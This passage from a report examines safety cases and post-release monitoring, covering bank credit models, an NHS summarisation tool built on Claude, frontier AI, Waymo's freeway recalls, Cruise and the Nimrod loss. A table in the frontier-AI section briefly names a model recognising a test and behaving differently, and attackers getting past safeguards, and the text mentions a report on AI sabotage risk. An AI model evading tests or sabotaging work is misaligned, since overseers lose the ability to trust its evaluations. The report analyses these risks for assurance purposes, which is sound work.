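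The Monetary Authority of Singapore took a more formal approach in November 2025, when it proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions, including those that use generative AI and AI agents. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI systems and rate each one by its possible impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. They would apply controls in proportion to the rating, including checks on data and fairness, human oversight and monitoring. The authority took comments until the end of January 2026 and proposed giving firms 12 months to adapt after it issued the final version.

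These ideas closely resemble model risk management, but the Singapore proposal covers the systems the American guidance leaves out. It also covers insurers, which SS1/23 does not.

### Would safety cases help?

A good validation file already contains much of a safety case, including the model's purpose, the evidence and independent criticism of the model. Rewriting every file as a diagram of claims would take a large bank a long time, and most of its models could not do serious harm quickly.

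Safety cases could still fill two gaps. The first concerns people outside the bank. The American guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and the PRA's definition emphasises the firm's finances, legal compliance and reputation. A bank could therefore validate a model thoroughly without asking how many reliable borrowers the model turns away. If a safety case had to show that the model rarely refuses people who would have repaid, the bank would need evidence about refused applicants, such as the results of the 600 test loans.

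The second gap is between models and the systems around them. Knight's order software followed fixed rules, so it would probably not count as a model under the American guidance. A safety case for the whole system might have claimed that it never sends more shares to the market than a customer ordered. A reviewer who asked for evidence would have had to find out how each server counted completed trades, and might have discovered the old code. But Knight did not have a second person check the installation, so it might also have written a careless safety case.

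Banks would gain most from full safety cases for systems that can act faster than people can intervene, such as trading software and AI agents that move money. For an ordinary credit model, a page or two in the validation file could set out the claim about customers, the main reasons to doubt it and the evidence against those doubts. Supervisors would also have to read some of these arguments before a loss occurs, because the validators who write them work for the bank.

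## Building on a general-purpose model

A bank that trains its own credit model can show its validators the data and explain each design choice. It cannot do this for a loan assistant built on a language model it bought, because the supplier did the training. A hospital that uses such a model to summarise patients' notes, or a carmaker that uses one to interpret camera images, has the same problem.

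Buyers rarely know what is in a model's training data, so they cannot tell whether a good test score reflects skill or memorized test questions. The supplier may also change or retire the model. Companies in Britain's AI Airlock told the MHRA that bought models can change in ways that are hard to trace to any single event. A program that labels scans "bleed" or "no bleed" can be wrong in only two ways, but a language model can write almost anything. Its summary can omit an allergy, invent a symptom or turn "likely pneumonia" into "pneumonia".

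### The NHS summarisation tool

NHS England ran into all these difficulties with Safe Summarisation, a prototype for its Federated Data Platform, the national system that connects hospitals' data. NHS England describes the tool and its tests in MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026). The tool takes the notes from a patient's hospital stay and asks a language model to copy out the relevant quotes. In response to further requests, the model turns the quotes into a four-part summary: what the patient reported, what staff observed, their assessment and the plan. The model then lists points for the user to check. The user can accept each part, edit it or have someone rewrite it.

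The tool's intended purpose covers any hospital, speciality or patient. It is not meant to diagnose or prescribe, and NHS England intends to self-certify it as a Class I device, the lowest-risk class.

The tool could drift beyond that purpose without anyone deciding that it should. A summary that mentions low haemoglobin repeats a test result, but adding that the patient seems to have iron deficiency anaemia comes close to a diagnosis. NHS England also hopes to produce briefings for team meetings and summaries for patients, who are less able than a doctor to spot an error. Experts quoted in MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* regarded a move from professional to lay users, or from adults to children, as a significant change. But the stated purpose already includes patients of every age and lists patients among the eventual readers, so neither move would change it.

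The tool's instructions forbid new diagnoses, and ordinary code checks that every quote appears word for word in the notes. This check can catch an invented quote, but not a sentence the model should have copied but left out.

### Measuring what a summary leaves out

To check for omissions, clinicians wrote 49 questions that a good summary should answer. A language model answers each question twice, once from the notes and once from the summary, and a program scores how closely the two answers agree in meaning. A score above 0.7 counts as strong agreement. If a score is below 0.4, the summary goes to a person. If the notes contain an answer and the summary does not, the score is zero.

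An average of these scores can hide a dangerous omission. Suppose a summary scores 0.9 on 48 questions and 0 on another because it leaves out a penicillin allergy. Its average is still 0.88, well within the top band. NHS England also examines the scores question by question, but it has not decided how to give serious errors more weight.

A second language model scores the summaries on qualities such as completeness, readability and groundedness (whether the notes support the summary's claims). The team had not yet calibrated this scoring when it ran the same notes through the process 500 times. Every run received the maximum score for groundedness, but completeness scores varied widely. A hospital that tested each summary only once could mistake this random variation for a change in the model.

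### What a planned update would require

The team wrote a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) for its updates and tested it by replacing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The team first compared the two models' training, reasoning, handling of long texts and other features, and judged the change less risky than moving to another supplier's model. NHS England had trained neither model, so this comparison depended heavily on what Anthropic had disclosed.

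Both versions then summarised two weeks of synthetic notes. The plan required that no measure become significantly worse, and the team expected groundedness and completeness to improve.

| Measure | Result with the newer model |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Better |
| Conciseness | Better |
| Readability | Worse |
| Groundedness | No significant difference |

The update failed these criteria because readability fell. The newer model seemed to put more information into each summary. NHS England treated the drop in readability as a matter for human judgement and concluded that a PCCP might be able to manage such model replacements. Relying on judgement in this way is reasonable in an experiment, but in a live plan it would let the maker excuse a failed test after seeing the result.

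The rule also has a statistical flaw. With few enough notes, even a much worse model would show no significant difference. A non-inferiority margin, like those in medical trials, would solve this problem.

Changes to the model's instructions need similar care. The team found that the model's output was more complete when it was told it was a senior consultant and more readable when it was told it was an administrative assistant. The workshop's experts worried that a series of small edits, none of which would require a new assessment by itself, could add up to a different product.

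Monitoring was harder. When the team introduced an invented disease halfway through four weeks of notes, its measures did not detect the change. The summarising model could infer roughly what the disease was from the surrounding text, and the judging model had no more information about it. Completeness fell only after the team removed the symptoms and other context from the notes. The experts thought that changes nobody can monitor adequately should be left out of a PCCP, which would exclude some of the updates a language model is most likely to need.

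All these results come from synthetic notes. No clinician used the tool under time pressure, and the team did not complete its test for over-reliance. *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* (Templeman-Coleman, 2026) reports the NHS team's more optimistic view that monitoring can both trigger an update and check its effects, provided the tool stays within its intended use.

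A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) may also have no legal role in Britain if the device is Class I, because the draft of the new device regulations excludes that class from its PCCP provisions. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) gives December 2026 as the expected adoption date.

### What a buyer can do

A buyer can ask for a fixed version of the model and record which version produced each output. This prevents the supplier from replacing the model without notice, but only while the supplier keeps that version running, and the supplier may still change the filters around it. A buyer can avoid both problems by downloading a model and running it itself, but then has to maintain and secure it.

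Public test scores are weak evidence of how well a model will do a particular job, so the buyer should test it in its actual workflow. A bank could give loan officers files with known errors and see whether they notice when the assistant repeats one. Limiting the assistant's output also helps, because fixed fields, each with a link to the source document, are easier to check than a free-form recommendation.

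The contract should cover notice of changes, access to test results, reports of serious faults and a period in which the old and new versions both run. The notice period has to be long enough for the buyer to finish testing the new version. If a hospital needs 70 days to test a replacement and the supplier gives 60 days' notice, the hospital will have to go without the tool or use a model it has not finished testing. A small hospital may have little power to negotiate these terms, which is an argument for buying through a national body.

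### What the EU AI Act makes suppliers hand on

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the AI Act has required suppliers of new general-purpose models to give companies that build on them enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limits. Annex XII lists the minimum information required, including the model's intended tasks, architecture and licence, the formats it accepts, instructions for integrating it, and the type and origin of its training data.

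The minimum list does not include test results. Suppliers of the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must record their evaluation results in a separate file for the authorities. A hospital could therefore receive everything on the list without learning how often the model omits facts from long documents.

Article 25 goes further for high-risk systems by requiring the maker and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply with the Act. This duty, like the other high-risk duties, does not apply yet. It will not directly help carmakers, whose vehicles come under separate law, or NHS England, which is outside the EU. The Act also leaves the parties to decide what help is necessary, so the maker still needs to know what to ask for.

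### Safety cases for the most capable models

Since 2024, researchers have proposed that developers write safety cases about catastrophic risks from their most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier models. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer claims that the model has less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Nobody could confirm that figure from experience, since by the rule of three it would take 30 million years without such an event. The developer therefore has to argue from what the model can do and what would stop it from causing one.

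| Argument | Claim | Typical evidence | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause a catastrophe even if someone tried to use it for one | Tests of dangerous skills, such as helping to make a biological weapon | Better prompting reveals a skill that the testers missed |
| Safeguards | The model has dangerous skills, but controls prevent their use | Experts' attempts to get past filters and monitoring | An attacker finds a method that the experts did not try |
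| Trustworthiness | The model would not use its skills to cause a catastrophe | Tests of its behaviour and studies of its internal workings | The model recognises a test and behaves differently |

The simplest safety argument is that a model is not capable of causing serious harm, but this argument stops working as models improve. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. Its argument for release then had to rest on those safeguards.

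Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks, the company-wide policies that set out when a model needs more protection. Buhl and colleagues think a safety case must also justify these policies' thresholds.

The reports that developers publish with new models usually fall short of a safety case. They present many test results and a decision to release, but seldom a stated level of acceptable risk or a full argument connecting the results to it. Anthropic came closer in October 2025 with a pilot report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work. In it, Anthropic argued that the risk was very low but not negligible, and it also published an outside review by the evaluation organisation METR. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also calls for developers to explain to the AI Office why the remaining risks are acceptable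 and when that justification would no longer hold. Such a justification is close to a safety case, but a model's buyers have no general right to see it.

### The safety engineers' objection

Feakins and colleagues, the York group that objects to depending on tests of the finished model, argue that this work relies on the reputation of safety cases without using the methods that earned it. If developers drop those methods, the success of safety cases in nuclear power or aviation is no reason to expect them to work for AI.

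They want a safety case to start with the design, so it might cover a developer's decision to remove dangerous material from the training data or to reject a design that hides the model's reasoning. They also object to writing separate cases for different phases, such as the first phase of training, because decisions in one phase affect the risks in another. They think arguments about a company's safety culture matter more as models become more powerful and harder to understand, and disagree with a suggestion that these arguments matter only for less capable models.

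One published safety case template cites test results as direct support for the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but omits the basic step of explaining why those tests are sufficient. A reader cannot tell whether the model lacks the skill or the tests were too easy.

Lee and colleagues want to adapt the older practice because many of a model's abilities become known only after training, too late for a list of hazards written at the design stage. They want developers to revise safety cases as tests reveal new abilities, and to link claims to current measurements. They also accept comparative arguments, though the system used for comparison may never have had a safety assessment itself.

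These positions are compatible. Late discovery is a good reason to test more, but developers should still record why they chose their data and training methods. The York group's comparison with aircraft engines has limits, because an engine maker can calculate how a thicker blade will affect strength, while a developer who removes biology papers from the training data still has to test whether the model has lost the dangerous skill.

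### Whether a supplier's safety case can support the buyer's

In rail, the safety case for a level crossing can build on the supplier's general safety case for the train detector. Frontier AI safety cases don't yet work this way. Buhl and colleagues exclude companies that build products on frontier models, and they consider only catastrophic harm. A model could meet their target of 1 in 10 million for such harm and still omit a patient's allergy from one summary in a hundred.

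A supplier's safety case can support narrower claims, for example that the model is a particular version, that outsiders cannot easily tamper with it, or that it resists certain kinds of misuse. To support broader claims, it would have to give error rates for defined tasks, the conditions of each test, and the changes that would invalidate the results. The buyer could then treat those results as assumptions and check them in its own workflow, but it would still have to make the whole argument about its own users and patients.

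NHS England's model comparison shows that a supplier's safety rating may reveal little about a product. The team listed the older Claude model under Anthropic's safety level 2 and the newer one under level 3, and expected the newer one to refuse fewer requests. Those levels describe protections against catastrophic misuse and theft, not how a model handles a patient's notes. The team therefore recommended testing both models on notes about overdoses and self-harm, and having clinicians review any new kinds of content the newer model extracted. A filter that blocks discussion of poisons might strengthen the supplier's safety case but weaken the hospital's if it makes the tool omit an overdose from a discharge summary.

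## Monitoring, updating and withdrawing a released system

The claims in a safety case can become false after release, for example when a supplier replaces a language model, doctors start using a tool for something new, or a city closes a road in a way the developers never tested. Somebody therefore has to keep checking the claims and decide when to change or withdraw the system.

### Indicators tied to claims

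UL 4600 asks for in-service measurements called safety performance indicators. Each one belongs to a particular claim and has a threshold beyond which the company should stop believing that claim. This distinguishes them from the figures most companies already track, such as complaints and crashes. The total number of trips is useful to managers but is not a safety performance indicator, because no claim becomes false when it rises.

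American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. Suppose a robotaxi company claims that its cars illegally pass a stopped bus at most once in 10,000 encounters, and supports this with three smaller claims:

- the car detects the bus and its lights;
- the car stops;
- the car stays stopped until the lights go off.

If the fleet encounters 20,000 stopped buses a month, the claim allows an average of two illegal passes a month. Some months will be worse by chance, so the company sets the alarm to trigger at six or more. A fleet that just meets the claim would then cause a false alarm about once in five years. If the true rate quadrupled, the chance of an alarm in the first month would be 81%.

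Suppose the cars make nine illegal passes in March. Engineers watch the recordings and find that in eight cases the car detected the bus and stopped, but set off too soon. The fault lies mainly with the third claim. The evidence for that claim came from simulations in which every bus switched off its lights within 20 seconds. The company now knows which tests to add, and it can keep its cars off school routes at the start and end of the school day until it has a fix.

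NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus, then drove off while its lights were still on or its stop arm was still out. Waymo said that every affected car had new software by 17 November 2025. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported incidents happened after the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. A company should therefore keep tracking the relevant indicator after a fix.

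Good indicators count dangerous behaviour as well as harm. Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing, so a company that waited for injuries would have learned of the fault much later.

### What incident reports miss

The law mostly requires companies to report harm. Once the EU AI Act's high-risk duties apply, providers will generally have 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it, or 10 days if someone may have died because of it. American carmakers have to report certain crashes, but a regulator who reads only crash reports will not learn about a robotaxi that enters a construction site without crashing.

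Confidential reporting can reveal hazards that monitoring indicators do not yet cover. In aviation, NASA has run a confidential system since 1976 through which American pilots and air traffic controllers can report near misses and mistakes. People report more when they do not expect punishment. The reports cannot give a reliable rate of such events, because nobody knows how many go unreported.

### Drift and the sepsis alarm

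To detect drift, a developer can compare a system's inputs or its results with those at the time of approval. Results are better evidence, but they may arrive late. It takes a bank months to learn whether a borrower will default, so it also monitors who is applying.

Many banks use a measure called the population stability index. They divide applicants into bands by credit score and compare each band's share at approval, *e*, with its share now, *a*:

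*index* = sum over all bands of (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*)

Suppose the lowest band grows from 20% to 30% of applicants, the middle band stays at 50%, and the top band shrinks from 30% to 20%. The index is about 0.08. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.1 need no action, even though the share of applicants in the riskiest band has grown by half. The index also does not measure whether the model's predictions have become less accurate. In a recession, for example, the same kinds of people may apply but default more often, and the index would not register the change.

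An American sepsis alarm used in hundreds of hospitals performed poorly from the start and later drifted. The health records company Epic built it to warn staff that a patient might be developing sepsis. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. It ranked a stay with sepsis above one without it 63% of the time, while Epic had reported 76% to 83%. At the alert threshold the researchers studied, it missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (67%). It raised an alert in 6,971 stays, only 843 of which involved sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case.

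When Covid-19 arrived, many more patients had fevers without bacterial sepsis. In a second study, Wong and colleagues found that daily alerts at 24 hospitals rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled. The researchers did not establish how many of the extra alerts were wrong, and Covid patients were often very ill. But Michigan's hospital judged that the program produced too many spurious alerts, and its committee for clinical AI switched it off in April 2020.

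A hospital can check the number of alerts per patient every day because the count doesn't depend on a final diagnosis. A large jump is a good reason to investigate, and sometimes to pause the program while doctors work out which patients have sepsis. Michigan also had people with the authority to switch the program off. But Michigan could not have discovered from the count that the program missed two-thirds of cases, because the number of alerts can stay steady even when the program misses that many. Discovering the problem required a local study with confirmed diagnoses.

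### What to approve again after a change

When a developer changes a system or its setting, it can use the links between claims and evidence in the safety case to find which evidence to review. For a self-driving car, a new camera affects the claims about detection, while a move to a new city affects the claims about road layouts and local driving habits, even if the software stays the same. Without those links, the developer has to repeat every test or guess which ones to repeat.

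One change can also need approval from more than one regulator. In November 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved a new Waymo vehicle, the Ojai, and a larger operating area that included San Diego and Sacramento. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* shows that the company then had to ask the state's Public Utilities Commission to approve a revised passenger safety plan. Even if the driving software works as well as before, passengers may need help with an unfamiliar vehicle in an unfamiliar city, for example if they are locked out.

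Developers should retest related behaviour too, because a system that gets better at avoiding one hazard may get worse at avoiding another. For small updates, a medical device maker can agree the tests in advance through a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). But if an indicator has already crossed its threshold, the maker should first check whether the claims behind that plan are still true.

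### Safety cases that update themselves

Reviewing a safety case by hand is slow, so several researchers have proposed connecting it to live data. Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli (2015) described a "dynamic safety case" in which a company identifies the claims it is least sure of, monitors data that bear on them, analyses how the data affect the argument, and changes the system or the safety case in response. Carmen Cârlan and colleagues adapted the idea in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). They proposed software that checks the argument whenever an indicator changes and alerts the people responsible to claims that no longer have enough support.

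In the school bus example, the software could mark the claim about staying stopped, and every claim that depends on it, as unsupported once illegal passes exceeded the threshold. A manager could then no longer approve a release without seeing the problem.

The software can check only written claims, so a hazard missing from the safety case will have no indicator. Measurement is also difficult if the system has to detect its own mistakes. A car that fails to detect a closed lane will not record that it entered one. The company has to find out another way, such as by comparing the car's route with the road agency's list of closures.

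Updating a safety estimate automatically can also make people too confident. Suppose engineers have fixed a fault that made cars enter closed lanes. They think there is an even chance that the fix works, in which case a car will enter 1 closure in 10,000. Otherwise it will enter 1 in 500. After the cars have passed 1,500 closures without entering any, a program that counts each pass as an independent test would raise the probability that the fix works to about 95%. But if the cars passed only 30 different closures, 50 times each, and the software always does the same thing at a given closure, they have passed only 30 independent tests, and the probability should be about 51%.

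A person has to decide what counts as new evidence. That person, or preferably someone with less of a stake in the product, should approve any change to an alarm threshold, because a company can silence an alarm by raising the threshold.

### Waymo opens its freeway service

Waymo expanded its freeway service in stages. Employees began riding in driverless cars on Phoenix freeways in early 2024. In November 2025, Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area (James, 2025, *Waymo robotaxis take to the freeway for the first time*). It later added other cities.

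In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists 13 incidents involving construction zones. On 11 April 2026 one car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a planned construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes where construction was under way. Some had failed to recognise the construction zone or had given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards.

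The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again. SFist (2026) reported that the pause covered the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided a week later to recall the driving system on 3,871 vehicles. The recall was a software update, and nobody had to bring in a car because Waymo owned them all.

The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one. It began installing the software on 16 June, began to resume freeway driving on 25 June and finished the installation by 29 June. At the end of July, NewsRadio WFLA's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) described a wider restart in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles.

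### The hazard returns

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed stretch of US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. There had been earlier problems since the restart. Waymo's November recall filing reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

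| Waymo's action | Problem it followed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| April: better awareness of planned closures | Six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs | Seven cars drove between cones in the Bay Area on 18 May |
| June: software update and changes to operations | Cars failed to recognise construction zones or gave priority to other hazards | Eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November |
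| 6 November: update to reduce exposure to closed lanes | The eight incidents | Three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November |
| Mid-November: no driverless freeway rides | Eleven incidents since 1 October, and California's order | No final fix by 30 November |

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California. The order covered Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the department called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the latest incidents followed earlier restrictions and fixes.

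Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide. According to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), the company had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas. Rides on ordinary streets continued, as did freeway tests with a trained specialist behind the wheel.

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, which each appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes. The other concerns intersections where police direct traffic, and followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had fixed the intersection problem by 6 November. At the end of the month it was still working on the freeway problem, and its interim remedy is to keep its cars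 off freeways, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

### What the stages did and did not prevent

Because a permit covers a stated operational design domain, California could withdraw the dangerous part of the service and leave the rest. Passengers can still cross San Francisco in a Waymo. A narrow restriction disrupts the company and its customers much less than a suspension, so it is easier for a regulator to act early. Waymo can also narrow its own domain. When its cars drove into flooded roads in the spring, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim remedy, according to *Ads software may allow vehicle to drive onto a flooded roadway* (2026). It still had to suspend service in four southern cities in May because of extreme weather and further trouble with floods.

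The return to the freeways was less well controlled. Each fix dealt with the causes that engineers had just found, but road workers' safety depended on the broader claim that the cars would stay out of closed lanes, whatever the cause. An indicator that counted every entry into a closed lane would have recorded each failure, whereas one that counted only missed ramp signs might have shown a success in May while cars were driving between cones.

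In May Waymo restricted freeway driving the day after seven cars entered closed lanes. In the autumn it kept the service running through eight incidents in about five weeks, and California acted before Waymo did. Outsiders cannot tell whether those incidents crossed any of Waymo's own thresholds. A rule requiring a return to supervised driving after any new entry into a closed lane would probably have stopped the service in October. Such a rule is strict but reasonable for a known hazard after two attempts to fix it.

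Twelve of the 13 incidents in the June recall happened on two days, which suggests that one confusing layout can cause errors in every car that reaches it. Waymo has not published how many closures its cars passed correctly, so outsiders cannot calculate whether the June update reduced the incident rate.

### Setting the overall record beside it

By Waymo's own count, its vehicles still have 82% fewer injury crashes overall than human drivers. The company also reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn's closed-lane incidents. The total crash record alone would have given little reason to stop the service.

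That record is weak evidence about this hazard. The human benchmark leaves out freeways, and few of the people Waymo's cars meet are road workers standing in a lane they expect to be empty. Even if the eleven incidents without a collision were independent, the chance that the next one will cause a collision could still be as high as 24%. The good record does support letting the cars keep driving on city streets, where most of the evidence comes from, and the DMV's order allows that.

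According to Potter, the DMV wants Waymo to show that its driverless cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before they return to freeways. The DMV has given no timetable, and the published accounts mention no pass mark. If the DMV wanted 95% confidence that a car would enter fewer than 1 in 1,000 closures, Waymo's cars would need to encounter 3,000 different closures without entering any. Some of these should be closures that Waymo did not choose and that its engineers did not use to develop the fix.

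### Cruise and the missing part of the story

California imposed a much broader sanction on Cruise, which General Motors owned. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, but its software misread the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff met the DMV the next day. The DMV later said that staff had shown it video of the first impact but not of the dragging. Cruise said it had played the full recording. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had tried to show the whole video, but that a poor internet connection may have interfered. They also found that nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud, although many employees knew about it.

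On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, citing danger to the public and misrepresentation. Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide two days later. In November it recalled 950 vehicles to change how they behaved after a crash. It had a technical remedy within weeks, but it still lost both permits, as a California State Assembly paper records. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report and $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA over incomplete crash reports. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

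Waymo's dispute with California is about how its cars drive. Its June filing gives the date and number of the incidents, and the company told Quartz (2026) that it had restricted freeway driving voluntarily. A regulator can respond to that kind of account with a narrow restriction and a list of things the company must prove. This is not safe if the regulator doubts the company's account, because the indicators, incident reports and evidence of a fix all come from the company. Regulators could reduce this dependence by requiring companies to hand over the complete recording of a serious incident within a fixed time, whether or not anyone asks for it.

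## Judging whether a safety case is sound

A regulator that relies on a company's own account must be able to tell a sound safety case from one that is merely reassuring. Britain's Ministry of Defence failed to do this with the safety case for the Nimrod, a military reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had escaped and ignited on a hot-air duct, in a compartment the crew could not reach.

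### A safety case for an aircraft everyone thought was safe

The Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the whole Nimrod fleet eighteen months before the aircraft was lost, with BAE Systems, the manufacturer, doing most of the work. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* lists what was wrong with the Nimrod safety case so that people writing them today can avoid the same mistakes.

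| Claim in the safety case | What was true |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the compartment | The compartment had neither |
| The duct was hot only while the engines were starting | Crews used it routinely throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the ducts cool | The insulation had gaps, and some parts had none |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006 the fleet had about one leak a fortnight |

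The people who flew and repaired Nimrods could have corrected these errors, but BAE wrote its part without their help, and very few of them knew the safety case existed.

Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, including the fire hazard at the duct. At the handover meetings, BAE deliberately did not disclose how much remained unresolved. The ministry's project team accepted the work and later rated the fire hazard "tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the safety case without reading any of BAE's reports.

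All three organisations assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years, but the fleet's record should have worried them. One crew had ditched a Nimrod after a fire that could not be put out, and a hot-air duct had ruptured on another in November 2004, while the safety case was unfinished.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, write them in-house and give crews and mechanics a major role. The review also proposed renaming them "risk cases", so that authors would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. The ministry later rejected risk cases, according to Feakins and colleagues.

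Railway safety cases had problems similar to the Nimrod's. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls evidence from the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A railway inspector called the use of outside consultants to write safety cases "completely ineffective", and another witness complained that auditors followed paper trails without checking what happened on the ground. Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly.

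### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed STPA, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that having to show that a system is safe leads people to look for evidence that it is and to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't, a tendency known as confirmation bias. A regulator who reads the finished argument may then adopt the same way of thinking.

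Leveson proposes that engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe, starting early enough to change the design, and that regulators require a specific process. In a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Leveson (2014) argued that a required process is not open to confirmation bias, because the company does not choose what to show the regulator. In the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, Leveson describes a "paperwork culture" in which employees write elaborate safety arguments and spend little time making anything safer.

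Other engineers on the mailing list disagreed. Peter Ladkin (2014) asked why the people who approve civil aircraft do not suffer badly from the same bias. Another post, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, reports that some companies present the same argument for the same equipment under both systems, and that its author had seen no systematic bias among assessors who work with safety cases. That is one person's experience, and a colleague might not notice an assessor's bias.

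The 737 MAX is better evidence against Leveson's claim about process. Boeing had to follow a prescribed process, yet its engineers kept assuming that pilots would respond within seconds, even after one pilot failed to do so in a simulator test. People following a prescribed process still have to choose assumptions and severity ratings, and they can choose the convenient ones.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, argue that some of the criticisms rest on false premises, such as the idea that developers write safety cases only at the end of development. But they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) replies that a good safety case must also examine why the system might be unsafe. Hobbs is more pessimistic in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015), and says research has shown that producing a safety case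 free of the bias is extremely difficult or even impossible.

Researchers could settle part of this dispute by planting hazards in a design, having some teams write a safety case and others follow a prescribed hazard analysis, and counting how many hazards each team finds. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Meanwhile, Leveson's advice to look for danger first is worth following under either system, because it takes little effort and addresses a weakness both sides acknowledge.

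### What researchers found in real safety arguments

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues looked for faulty reasoning in published safety arguments. They found only eight public ones and chose three that a reader without specialist knowledge could understand. Two of the researchers read each argument separately, marked steps that did not follow, and then agreed on which were real faults.

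| Safety argument | Faults the first reviewer found | Faults the second reviewer found | Found by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing European airspace as a whole | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

A common fault was evidence that did not bear on the claim. The first argument contained four reasons for believing that pilots' training was well designed, but three of them established only that somebody had specified the training. The airspace argument was that the whole would be safe if each region were, but it did not cover what happens when a controller in one region hands an aircraft to a controller in the next.

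Only 8 of the 45 faults were noticed by both reviewers. This is partly because one of them stopped marking a fault that kept recurring, but it still suggests that a single reviewer will miss many faults. The overlap can also be used to estimate roughly how many faults both reviewers missed. In the airspace argument, the second reviewer found 4 of the first reviewer's 10 faults, or 40%. If the second reviewer also found 40% of all the faults, the 8 they found imply a total of about 20, of which both reviewers missed about 6. The true number is probably higher, because two people tend to notice the same obvious faults.

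The study has limits. The researchers expected to find fallacies, so they may have had confirmation bias themselves. For the two aviation arguments, they read only the diagrams, although the accompanying text might have filled some of the gaps. They also did not examine whether the systems were dangerous.

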